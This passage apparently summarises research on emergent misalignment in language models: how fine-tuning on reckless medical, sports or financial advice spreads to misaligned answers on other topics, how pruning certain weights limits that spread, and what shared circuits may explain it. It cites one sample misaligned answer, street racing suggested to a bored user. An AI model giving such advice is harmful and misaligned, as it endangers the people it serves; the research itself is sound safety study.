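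The new experiment used three sets of bad advice, about medicine, extreme sports and finance. For each set, the researchers trained a copy of the model on the advice and used the copy's answers to find the weights to remove. They removed those weights from the original model before training it on bad advice. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and outside the training topic. For example, one model trained on risky financial advice suggested street racing to a bored user.

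Pruning reduced such answers, but removing random weights didn't. In most cases, removing weights found using one topic also reduced the effect of training on another. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour as well as unpruned ones did, so pruning limited only its spread. But all three topics involve reckless advice, which makes them more alike than malware and hate speech.

Other work points to shared components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) in three separately trained versions of Qwen2.5 3B. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were in the same places in every version, and their activations could partly replace one another. Some agreement is unsurprising, since all three versions started from the same model.

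Researchers still disagree about what the shared components represent, and shared weights are compatible with at least four kinds of explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three: training strengthens a misaligned persona already present in the model, the model picks up the intent or context that the examples imply, or misalignment spreads because of the training process itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that the model may also be forgetting its earlier safety training.

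The weights involved in emergent misalignment also differ at least partly from those that support answers to harmful requests. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights supporting such answers before training on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less.
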